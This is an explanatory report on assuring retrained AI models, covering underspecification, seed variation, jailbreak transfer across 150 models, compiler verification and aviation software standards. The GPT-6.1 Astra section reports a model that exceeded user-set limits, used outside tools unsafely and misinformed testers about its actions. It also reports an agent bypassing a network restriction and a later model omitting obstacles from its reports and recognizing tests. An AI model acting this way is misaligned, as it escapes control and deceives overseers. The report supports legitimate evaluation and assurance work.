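Small changes in data or reward add to the variation. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues of models that shared one long training run except for the last 1% of the text. After identical safety training, the models refused different requests. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that fine-tuning on narrow data can change a model's behavior well beyond the subject of that data.

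An update to the sepsis classifier starts from the current model, so random starting weights matter only if the supplier replaces a layer. The new records, the order of the data and rounding can still affect each update.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description of this problem. It calls a training procedure *underspecified* if the procedure can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Because their scores are equal, arbitrary details such as the seed determine which model the developer gets.

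Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is how many days a patient stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so you can't tell them apart from early case counts. But in the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 5% at the peak of the second.

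D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in the seed. Average accuracy on the ordinary test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. They then ran *stress tests*, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images.

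A larger classifier, first trained on about 300 million images, was more accurate on every stress test, but its copies still differed. When the researchers reduced the contrast of the images, the standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test. Accuracy varied little on some stress tests, such as changes in brightness, where the standard deviation among the ResNet-50 copies was 0.3 points.

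The medical cases are closer to the sepsis classifier. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random starting weights used in fine-tuning. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set, by more than the smaller number of photographs would explain. Two copies gave probabilities that were similarly reliable for all four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability for the new one. Among ten other models, which classified skin conditions, accuracy on one skin type varied more than chance would easily explain. This evidence was weaker, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

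They found the pattern in language models too. They trained five copies of BERT, a language model, from scratch, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, scoring between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how closely each model's association of professions with men or women followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others.

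Because of underspecification, models from the same procedure can respond differently to a new camera, and the tenth can fail where the first nine succeeded. A supplier who stress-tests January's model on elderly patients therefore can't assume that February's model will do as well, even if the two have the same overall sensitivity. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't guarantee. They also found that a model can have the required behaviour without being less accurate on the ordinary test. A supplier could therefore train ten candidates and keep the one that does best on the stress test, but would need fresh data to estimate its performance fairly.

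### Answers that change while the average holds

Two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test images, although their accuracy was nearly identical. On a harder set of objects photographed in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51% of the images. Copies of the larger classifier disagreed less often, on 6% of the ordinary images and 25% of the harder ones.

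The hospital's new classifier could have the same 90% sensitivity as the old one but miss a completely different ten patients in every 100 with sepsis, so 20 of them would get a different result. Doctors who had learned which patients the old classifier tended to miss would have to learn this again for the new one. A non-inferiority test would not detect these changes, because they cancel out in the average.

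Models with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, ten times on each of several sets of texts. On one set, accuracy averaged 51% with a standard deviation of 2 points, but recall (called sensitivity in medicine) averaged 59% with a standard deviation of 26 points. One run produced a model that found none of the positive cases. An accuracy of 51% suggests that the models had learned little, so a well-trained sepsis classifier would probably vary less. But a supplier who checks only accuracy across repeated runs could still miss a large change in sensitivity.

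The amount of variation depends heavily on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models with five random seeds on standard language tests. The standard deviation was 4.3 points (a variance of 18.22) on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.3 points on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. The paper suggests that variation is smaller when data sets are larger and the classes are easier to distinguish. No seed was best across all the tasks, so a supplier can't solve the problem by searching for one good seed.

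Models from one procedure can also be similar in some respects and very different in others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model, one of Alibaba's language models, to reason in Greek. Across three seeds, accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points. Every run reasoned entirely in Greek, and the reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers missing the final line that the scoring program needed ranged from 3% to 41%. A certificate for all three runs could therefore have covered the language of the reasoning but not the answer format.

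### Refusals in 150 language models

Chang and colleagues studied whether a *jailbreak* that works on one model also works on a second model trained on the same data and with the same safety training. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse.

They used 25 *data recipes*, each a different way of choosing and filtering the training text. For each recipe, they took three base models, each with a billion weights, that other researchers had trained from scratch with different seeds. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another program judged whether each answer was a refusal. For each pair of models, they then calculated the correlation between the failure rates on individual prompts, correcting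 for the noise from taking only 20 answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts worked best on both models.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with safety training in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, trained again from scratch | 0.844 |
| The same data, with a different seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the seed | 0.779 |

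Repeating the safety training in a different order made little difference. Training the base model again made nearly as much difference as switching to different data. The second row covers only one recipe, but the other comparisons ranked the same way in all 25 recipes. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, did not measurably increase agreement.

Researchers have collected attack templates, which are standard wordings that can carry many different harmful requests. The best of 91 templates against one model was also the best in 67% of pairs of models after a second round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new training run on the same data. A company that blocked the strongest attack it found on one model could not assume that it had blocked the strongest attack on the next.

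The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall. Differences between recipes explained about 49% of the variation in the average failure rate, base models from the same recipe about 32%, and safety training the remaining 19%. These shares are uncertain, with an interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe. Rules about data can therefore support a claim about the average failure rate better than a claim about particular prompts, though chance still accounts for much of the variation in that rate.

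Chang and colleagues checked their automated judge against their own readings of 1,200 answers from four models. The judge often missed refusals, and correcting for its errors lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. In the human readings, models sharing a base model still agreed more closely, so the judge's errors don't explain that result. The pattern also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and with a second set of safety data. All the models came from one family and were far smaller than commercial ones.

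They also found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as well on a model from another run of the same recipe, so a supplier can learn something about one model by testing another. For updates that start from the same base model, the correlation of 0.984 suggests that old test results remain a good guide. But that experiment changed only the order of the safety examples, whereas a monthly update also changes the examples themselves.

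*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found an effect whose direction was stable but whose size was uncertain. It fine-tuned models five times with different seeds, and the models became considerably more harmful in every case. In the most extreme case, though, one model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. A supplier with a limit of 0.80 might have accepted or rejected the same procedure by luck.

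Tests also have to separate differences between models from variation in one model's answers. Language models normally choose words with some randomness, which a setting called *temperature* controls. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying on 19.4% of prompts at a temperature of 1. They still switched on 7.8% at a temperature of 0, where software is meant to always pick the most likely word. Among prompts that got a harmful answer at least once, half would be expected to produce one within about two tries. An acceptance test that asks each question once could therefore reject a model in one run and pass the same model in the next, which is why Chang and colleagues asked every question 20 times.

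### How many runs would validate a procedure

A supplier can estimate how often a procedure fails by running it repeatedly and testing every model. The calculation is the one for sepsis patients flagged in a row, with models in place of patients. If n independent models all pass, the 95% upper bound on the share p of bad models is the value at which (1 − p)^n falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Models trained, all of which pass | 95% upper bound on the share of bad models |
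|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty passes in a row are therefore compatible with a procedure that produces a bad model about one time in seven. To get the bound on the failure rate down to 5%, the supplier needs 59 runs if no model fails and 93 if one does. It would need 149 passes in a row to support the assumption that 98% of candidates are acceptable. The same arithmetic applies to a manufacturer that validates a process on a few batches.

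The upper bound is pessimistic by design. Suppose instead that the supplier starts by treating every possible share of bad models as equally likely. After 20 models pass, the chance that the next one is good is 21/22, or about 95%. But the chance that all of the next 24 models, or two years of updates, are good is only 21/45, or about 47%.

A modest validation of the procedure works well alongside a test of each model. With the weak acceptance test described earlier, about 3.3% of the models that pass will be unacceptable if 14% of candidates are unacceptable, and about 1.1% if 5% are.

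The table assumes that the runs are independent and vary in the same ways as future updates. Twenty runs on January's records with different seeds measure the effect of changing the seed, but not the effect of training on February's records. A better validation would rerun the procedure for past months, using the records the supplier had at the time. Models that share an ancestor are also not independent. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 BERT models from only five base models. If all 100 had passed a test, the evidence about a sixth base model would be closer to that from five passes than from 100, and five passes give a bound of 45%. The bound also applies only to what the test measures.

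A supplier needs fewer runs if it measures the spread of scores instead of counting passes. If sensitivity follows a bell curve across runs, standard tables give the margin needed for 95% confidence that 95% of models meet the requirement. With ten runs, the average must be about 2.9 standard deviations above the limit, so a limit of 90% and a standard deviation of one point require an average of at least 92.9%. With only three runs, the margin rises to about 7.7 standard deviations, because three results give a poor estimate of the spread. This method relies on scores following a bell curve, under which a failure like that of the RoBERTa model that found no positive cases would be nearly impossible.

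Choosing between procedures also requires repeated runs. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of data recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked the two recipes in the opposite order from the average of all their models. A single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 points, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. Averaging over three base models reduced this error to 2.0 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimated that confirming an improvement of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each version, and confirming one of 3.2 points would take about 40. A supplier who changes a data rule after one good run may be responding to random variation between runs.

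### When a run is too costly to repeat

Retraining a small sepsis classifier 59 times might take a weekend. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Madaan and colleagues trained ten language models with seven billion weights, differing only in their starting weights. Each took about 15,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At that rate, 59 runs would take 885,000 chip-hours, or about 37 days on 1,000 chips. Even if all ten models were good, they would only put the share of bad models below 26%. Companies train their largest models at far greater expense, and would be unlikely to repeat a run just to measure the effect of chance. A single successful run would only put the share of bad models below 95%.

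A developer could instead repeat only the cheaper later stages, running safety training 20 times on one base model and testing each result. If all 20 passed, the 14% bound would apply to further runs of safety training on that base model, and the close agreement that Chang and colleagues found suggests that the resulting models would differ little. The evidence would no longer apply once the developer trained a new base model, and it might not apply if the developer changed the reward or the examples.

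Experiments on small models are another option. Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between shared and separate base models at all three sizes they tested, from 150 million to a billion weights, but nobody has shown that the pattern continues at commercial sizes. Companies change their data, rewards and methods from one release to the next, so a developer's series of good releases gives one result from each of several procedures, rather than repeated results from one.

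For the largest models, then, evidence from earlier models can suggest what to test, but it can't establish that the procedure rarely produces bad ones. Assurance depends mostly on testing each new model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, for use in ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's evaluations also found that the newer model was more likely to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorized scope.

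On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends, the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is finished, but worse at staying within the limits set by users. It could continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It also reported on its own work less reliably. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model misinformed testers about which actions it had and hadn't taken.

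Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and communication with users. Jain described a trade-off, which Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains as one between persistence and avoiding unauthorized actions. An agent that gives up at every obstacle is of little use, but some obstacles are deliberate restrictions. OpenAI said a separate incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got around a network restriction, involved a different model.

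Tests of the model itself caught the problem, and managers acted on the results. In the GPT-4o case, no test used in the release decision measured the fault. OpenAI already had relevant tests before GPT-6.1. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the earlier model's safety tests, has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. OpenAI has not published whether the same tests caught the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, what the model scored or what score would have been enough.

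OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how the training of GPT-6.1 differed from that of GPT-6, so outsiders don't know whether it changed the data, the rewards, the amount of training or several of these. OpenAI said it would look for the root cause. According to Engadget, the company planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour.

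The missing information matters for inherited assurance because different causes would call for different remedies. If OpenAI changed a reward to make the model more persistent, and this also encouraged it to overstep its authority, then the learning procedure changed and earlier evidence about it no longer applied. A rule requiring new approval for changed rewards would have covered that case. If the procedure stayed the same apart from chance, then it sometimes produces models that overstep, and the next run might do so again. The trade-off that Jain described makes the first explanation more likely, and so does the finding that repeated safety training on one base model changes refusals only slightly, though that finding comes from much smaller models and a different behaviour. OpenAI could tell the two explanations apart by repeating the training unchanged, if it could afford to.

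Even the trend before GPT-6.1 depended on who did the testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5 completed an unauthorized attack on outside software suppliers in none of its attempts (in a smaller set of tests), GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. OpenAI's own tests had found the opposite change between the last two models. The AISI exercises ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and AISI noted that the model may sometimes have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation. Both results can be right, since the tests covered different situations. But a supplier who certified that "each version stays within scope at least as well as the last" would have been right or wrong about GPT-6 Astra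 depending on the test.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had earlier paused training its most capable systems, then resumed with their internet access cut off. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the new model's system card by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. This is some evidence that behaviour can stay stable across versions, or that a developer can restore it after a regression.

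The recovery was incomplete. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, a fault in the same area as one that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that the new model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted the model's refusals in response. The new model showed more signs of recognising tests, so equal scores may overstate how similar the two models are in ordinary use. Outsiders can't tell how far the released model improved on the cancelled one, because OpenAI has not published its pass marks or GPT-6.1 Astra's scores.

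## Process-based assurance in software

Software engineers already depend on *compilers*, whose output they rarely inspect. A compiler translates the source code people write into the machine code a processor runs. It produces a new output for every program, much as a learning procedure produces a new model with every update. Most compiler faults cause a crash or an error message, but some cause a *miscompilation*, in which the compiler silently turns a correct program into a wrong one. Engineers can guard against miscompilation by proving that the compiler is correct or by checking each translation.

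### Proving the compiler once

CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of the programming language C, comes with a computer-checked proof of a theorem called *semantic preservation*, which Leroy (2009) describes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. The theorem is that if CompCert successfully compiles a program that never does anything C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero, then the machine code behaves as the source code prescribes. Behaviour here means whether the program finishes and what inputs and outputs it exchanges with the outside world.

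The theorem is an invariant in the sense used earlier, because it covers every program, including those nobody has written yet. If an engineer proves that the source code of a braking controller always responds to the pedal, the same is true of the compiled code. The theorem allows CompCert to report an error instead of producing code, so a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it, just as an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is Seldonian. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the source code is correct, so if the source code makes the controller brake at the wrong moment, the compiled code will too.

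The CompCert compiler works in 14 stages. For most of them, Leroy's team proved that each step of the stage's input program corresponds to steps of its output program with the same visible effects. If each stage preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, of which 14% define the compiler and 76% prove it correct. On a small set of benchmarks, programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second optimization level.

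### Checking each translation

*Translation validation* checks each output of a compiler, so the compiler itself needs no proof. A separate program, the validator, compares the output with its source and accepts the output only if it can establish that the two match. No validator can decide every case, so some correct translations fail the check. Leroy points out that an unproved compiler with a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler, if the system discards every output that the validator rejects.

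CompCert itself uses this method to assign variables to registers, which are a processor's few fast storage slots. Two variables in use at the same time can't share a register. Finding a good assignment is hard but checking one is easy, so an unproved program searches for the assignment and a short, proved program checks it.

*Proof-carrying code* moves the check to the customer. The producer sends the code with a proof that it has some property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. The customer runs a small checker on the proof and has to trust only that checker. Similarly, a hospital can use the certified box of weights to confirm for itself that every new weight is within its limits.

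Engineers at the nuclear company Framatome combine these methods to build software that shuts down reactors. As Berard and Kreckel (2026) explain in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, control engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, and a program turns the diagram into C. A second program checks that the C code contains every block and connection in the diagram and no others, and that each block runs after the blocks that feed it. The two programs may not share any code, because a shared fault could both cause an error and hide it. CompCert compiles the C only after this check. Nuclear practice still requires comprehensive testing of the finished software.

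Alive2, a validator that developers use to check changes to the LLVM compiler, examines only a fixed number of repetitions of a loop, so it can miss an error that appears later. It can also run out of time on complicated code. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the missing proofs and the proof checker Lean to accept or reject them. On a test set, the system proved all 74 valid transformations correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. The language model's mistakes cannot make the system accept a false result, provided that Lean is sound and the theorem is stated correctly.

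### Testing the compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested how well proofs and ordinary engineering work in practice. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

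CompCert also had bugs at first. One test function checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled code treated it as false. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. Two more occurred because the formal description of the processor left out the limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. CompCert therefore generated invalid instructions, which the next tool in the chain rejected.

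Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle stages, where a compiler rearranges code to make it faster, but all the other compilers had bugs there. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, a development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. Csmith didn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so these results don't cover them.

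*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports the same pattern over a longer period. None of the known problems were in the proved parts, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the final instructions. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions two instructions whose formal descriptions omitted some of their effects. Berard and Kreckel have since replaced the last stage's memory-copying code with a proved version.

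For someone certifying a learning procedure, where these bugs occurred is as useful as how many there were. They occurred where the proved part met the outside world, in reading the source, describing the processor and writing the output. A proof about the update algorithm wouldn't cover the similar boundaries in a learning procedure, where data enter, where someone defines the requirement and where the hospital installs the model.

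Yang and colleagues also ran a million random programs through successive versions of GCC and LLVM. GCC crashed less often with each release in its 3.x series, but that improvement did not carry over to version 4.0.0, which included major internal changes and crashed more often.

### Aviation rules for software and tools

Few aircraft programs have a proof of this kind. Airlines and regulators rely mostly on DO-178C, a standard that RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. It sets objectives for planning, writing requirements, reviewing, testing and controlling changes. The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do.

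| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 71 | Every condition in a decision, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

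At level A, someone other than the author must carry out the checks for 30 of the 71 objectives. Tests must come from the written requirements, and engineers must trace each piece of code back to one. Trained models can't satisfy the tracing rule, which is one reason aviation regulators are working on separate rules for "learning assurance".

A companion document, DO-330, covers software tools. A tool needs *qualification* if it replaces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output. The effort this takes depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the level of the flight software. Tool qualification level (TQL) 1 is the strictest.

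| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its result also replaces other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks the software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, whereas a checking tool can only miss one. At TQL-1, the maker of a code generator has to work about as rigorously as the author of level A flight software, with written requirements, independent reviews and the same thorough tests. At TQL-5, the user usually only has to state what the tool should do and show that it does so in their own setting. Qualification applies to a particular use on a particular project, and a new version of the tool needs an assessment of what has changed.

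Aircraft developers seldom qualify their compilers. Instead, they test the compiled program against its requirements, which also tests the compiler's work on that program. At level A, they must also examine any machine code they can't trace to the source code. Qualifying a tool is worthwhile if its maker can spread the cost over many outputs that would otherwise each need checking.

By the same rules, a learning procedure whose models go into use unchecked would fall into the most demanding category of tool. Its acceptance tests would be closer to a checking tool, which can pass a bad model but can't create one. If the hospital tests every candidate thoroughly, the procedure needs little qualification, as with a compiler whose output is tested. The light acceptance test in the argument for inherited assurance falls between no checking and thorough testing, so the procedure's qualification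 would have to cover whatever the test leaves out.

### Very low failure rates

Aviation relies on process because testing can't demonstrate the failure rates it needs. The estimate of 114,155 years that Habli and colleagues cite is a billion hours on one computer. Showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, since e⁻³ is about 5%. Even with 1,000 computers, that would take more than 340 years.

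Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical models that extrapolate from how quickly developers find and fix bugs also need too much testing. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each result. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 100 million hours. But showing by experiment that failures are independent at such low rates would take the same impossible amount of testing. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, separately written programs shared a substantial number of errors. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, so the degree of independence seems to depend on the kind of software.

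Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an assessor starts without strong beliefs and a program runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only about one half. A thousand hours of successful testing is therefore weak evidence about the next million. Anyone who claims a failure rate of one in a billion after such a test must have believed most of it beforehand, usually because of how the developers worked. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), Littlewood still described the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as relatively modest.

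This reason for relying on process doesn't apply to the sepsis classifier's sensitivity. A few hundred patients are enough to test a 90% requirement, so certifying the procedure would reduce the time and number of patients needed for testing, but each model could be tested without it. The reason does apply to harms that a large language model might cause once in many millions of conversations.

### Does a good process make good software?

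DO-178C doesn't state how often level A software will fail. As quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of development, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The standard therefore relies on the development process instead of a reliability measurement, and it gives no figure for how well the process serves as a substitute.

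McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, objected that there was little evidence linking the methods in process-based standards to the failure rates of the resulting software. He wanted developers to collect evidence about how their own product could become dangerous. A team could meet every objective in a standard and still leave a hazard unaddressed if the requirements never mentioned it. Habli and colleagues described this as the "inductive gap".

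Defenders of process standards can reply that DO-178C already requires a good deal of product evidence, since developers must run requirements-based tests on the finished code. They can also point out that investigators have rarely blamed a fatal civil aviation accident on code that failed to meet its requirements. That record is reassuring about the certification system as a whole, but it can't show which of the 71 objectives matter. Aircraft makers also employ experienced engineers, add backup systems and investigate accidents, any of which could explain part of the record.

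Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid (2013), in *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification*, applied both prescribed activities and a safety case to an aircraft's wheel brakes and concluded that the two approaches can complement each other. The activities generate evidence that experience has shown to be useful, and the safety case gives an explicit argument for why that evidence supports the safety of these particular brakes. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that developers can sometimes measure reliability, and that those who can but only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

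The dispute matters more for machine learning, because nobody has decades of experience with certified learning procedures to show whether a given set of data controls produces safe models. In *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), Littlewood and Strigini listed the need for "some rigour in the use of process-related evidence" as a research goal.

### How much of an old version's record counts for a new one

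A power station might replace a reactor protection system that has worked for years with a version its engineers believe is better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much of the old system's record an assessor may credit to the new one. Regulators already reason this way informally. One route to the US market for medical devices requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one, and French railway law requires a change to leave safety at least as good as before.

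Littlewood and colleagues measure a system by the probability that it fails when called on to act. Let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the new system's probability of failure is no higher than the old one's. The researchers ask the assessor only for beliefs that the assessor can justify, then find the worst result consistent with those beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would require a full set of prior beliefs about both systems.

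For example, suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The assessor has said nothing about how bad the new system might be in the remaining 10% of cases, so the worst case is that it always fails. The expected probability of failure is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009,

or about one failure in ten demands. The new system inherits almost none of the old one's reliability, because a small doubt about the replacement outweighs everything known about the original.

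Even a few tests help a great deal. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who is also only 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The worst-case figure is 0.0051 after the new system handles ten demands without failing, and 0.00104 after 1,000. It never falls below 0.001, even after a million successes, because the assessor has not said how likely it is that the old system is better than that, so both systems might fail exactly once in 1,000 demands. If the assessor can also justify a 50% belief that the old system has no faults, 10,000 successes bring the figure down to 0.000037.

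Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic for an assessor to take everything they believe about the old system as the starting point for the new one, even if they think the new one is better. The table gives the expected number of failures per million demands when the assessor's beliefs about the old system are spread around an average of 1,000.

| Demands handled without failure | Old system's record used directly | Worst case, 99% sure the new system is no worse | Worst case, 90% sure |
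|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 538 | 673 |
| 10,000 | 91 | 160 | 261 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 39 | 135 |

The shortcut is optimistic even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. In a similar example, after 100,000 successes, the expected number of failures per million is 26 in the worst case, but the shortcut gives only 9. Successful tests easily rule out a very bad system but not a mediocre one. If the improvement turned what could have been a very bad system into a mediocre one, the tests are less likely to rule it out, so the expected failure rate after testing is higher.

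Using an old system's record can even increase the amount of testing that an assessor needs. Littlewood and colleagues compare their figures with a standard calculation that ignores the old system and requires 99% confidence. To claim about 114 failures per million demands, an assessor who is 90% sure that the new system improves on the old one needs 100,000 successful tests, while the standard calculation requires about 40,000. An assessor who is certain of the improvement can claim 26 per million after 100,000 tests, while the standard calculation requires 175,000. The comparison is approximate because their method gives an average and the standard calculation gives a confidence bound.

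The same arithmetic applies to the sepsis classifier before anyone tests the new model. Suppose the current model is known to miss 8% of sepsis patients. If the supplier is 98% sure that the update is no worse, the worst-case expected miss rate is 0.98 × 8% + 2%, or 9.8%, just within the hospital's limit of 10%. If the supplier is only 97% sure, the rate is 10.8%, which is over the limit. The supplier has to justify the 98% again for each update, and the small doubts add up over 24 updates, as they do under a high-probability guarantee.

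The formulas for testing don't carry over as easily, because they assume that the new system passes every test. Even a good classifier misses some patients, so the supplier would need a version that allows for some failures. The formulas also assume that test outcomes are independent, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can build doubts about independence into the analysis.

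Littlewood and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment, if *c* is the confidence that the new environment is no more demanding. The Ariane 5 rocket reused part of Ariane 4's guidance system. Its first flight, in 1996, ended in an explosion less than a minute after launch, because its higher sideways speed produced a number too large for the software to store. The software's record on Ariane 4 was accurate but did not cover such speeds. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach to similar claims, such as "proven in use".

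### A compiler and a training algorithm

Leroy described compilers in his talk *Verifying a compiler* (2011) as "complicated programs with a simple specification". The source program determines what the compiled program should do on every input, so a proof can compare the two. A training algorithm has no such reference. The records of past patients give correct answers only for those patients, and many different models fit them equally well, as D'Amour and colleagues found. The supplier can't check a new model's answers for next month's patients against the records, because the records don't determine those answers.

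A proof can still cover several narrower claims about training:

- **The code does what the algorithm prescribes.** Each step can have an exact specification, such as averaging the pushes from a batch of records and moving the weights by a tenth of the result. A proof of this kind would support premise 3, that the approved procedure ran, but it would say nothing about whether the model is any good.
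- **The result stays within a stated limit.** The certified box is an example.
- **The algorithm rarely returns a bad model.** The Seldonian guarantee is of this kind.

The first of these claims covers nearly everything that needs assuring in a compiler, since the algorithm exists to preserve behaviour, but it leaves out most of what the hospital cares about in a learning procedure. The other two claims come closer to the hospital's concerns, but they need assumptions about patients that no computer can check from the code.

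A translation validator that accepts a translation has proved the translation correct for every input it covers, whereas an acceptance test on 3,700 sepsis patients gives a statistical estimate for similar patients. Adding more patients can't make the test equivalent to a proof.

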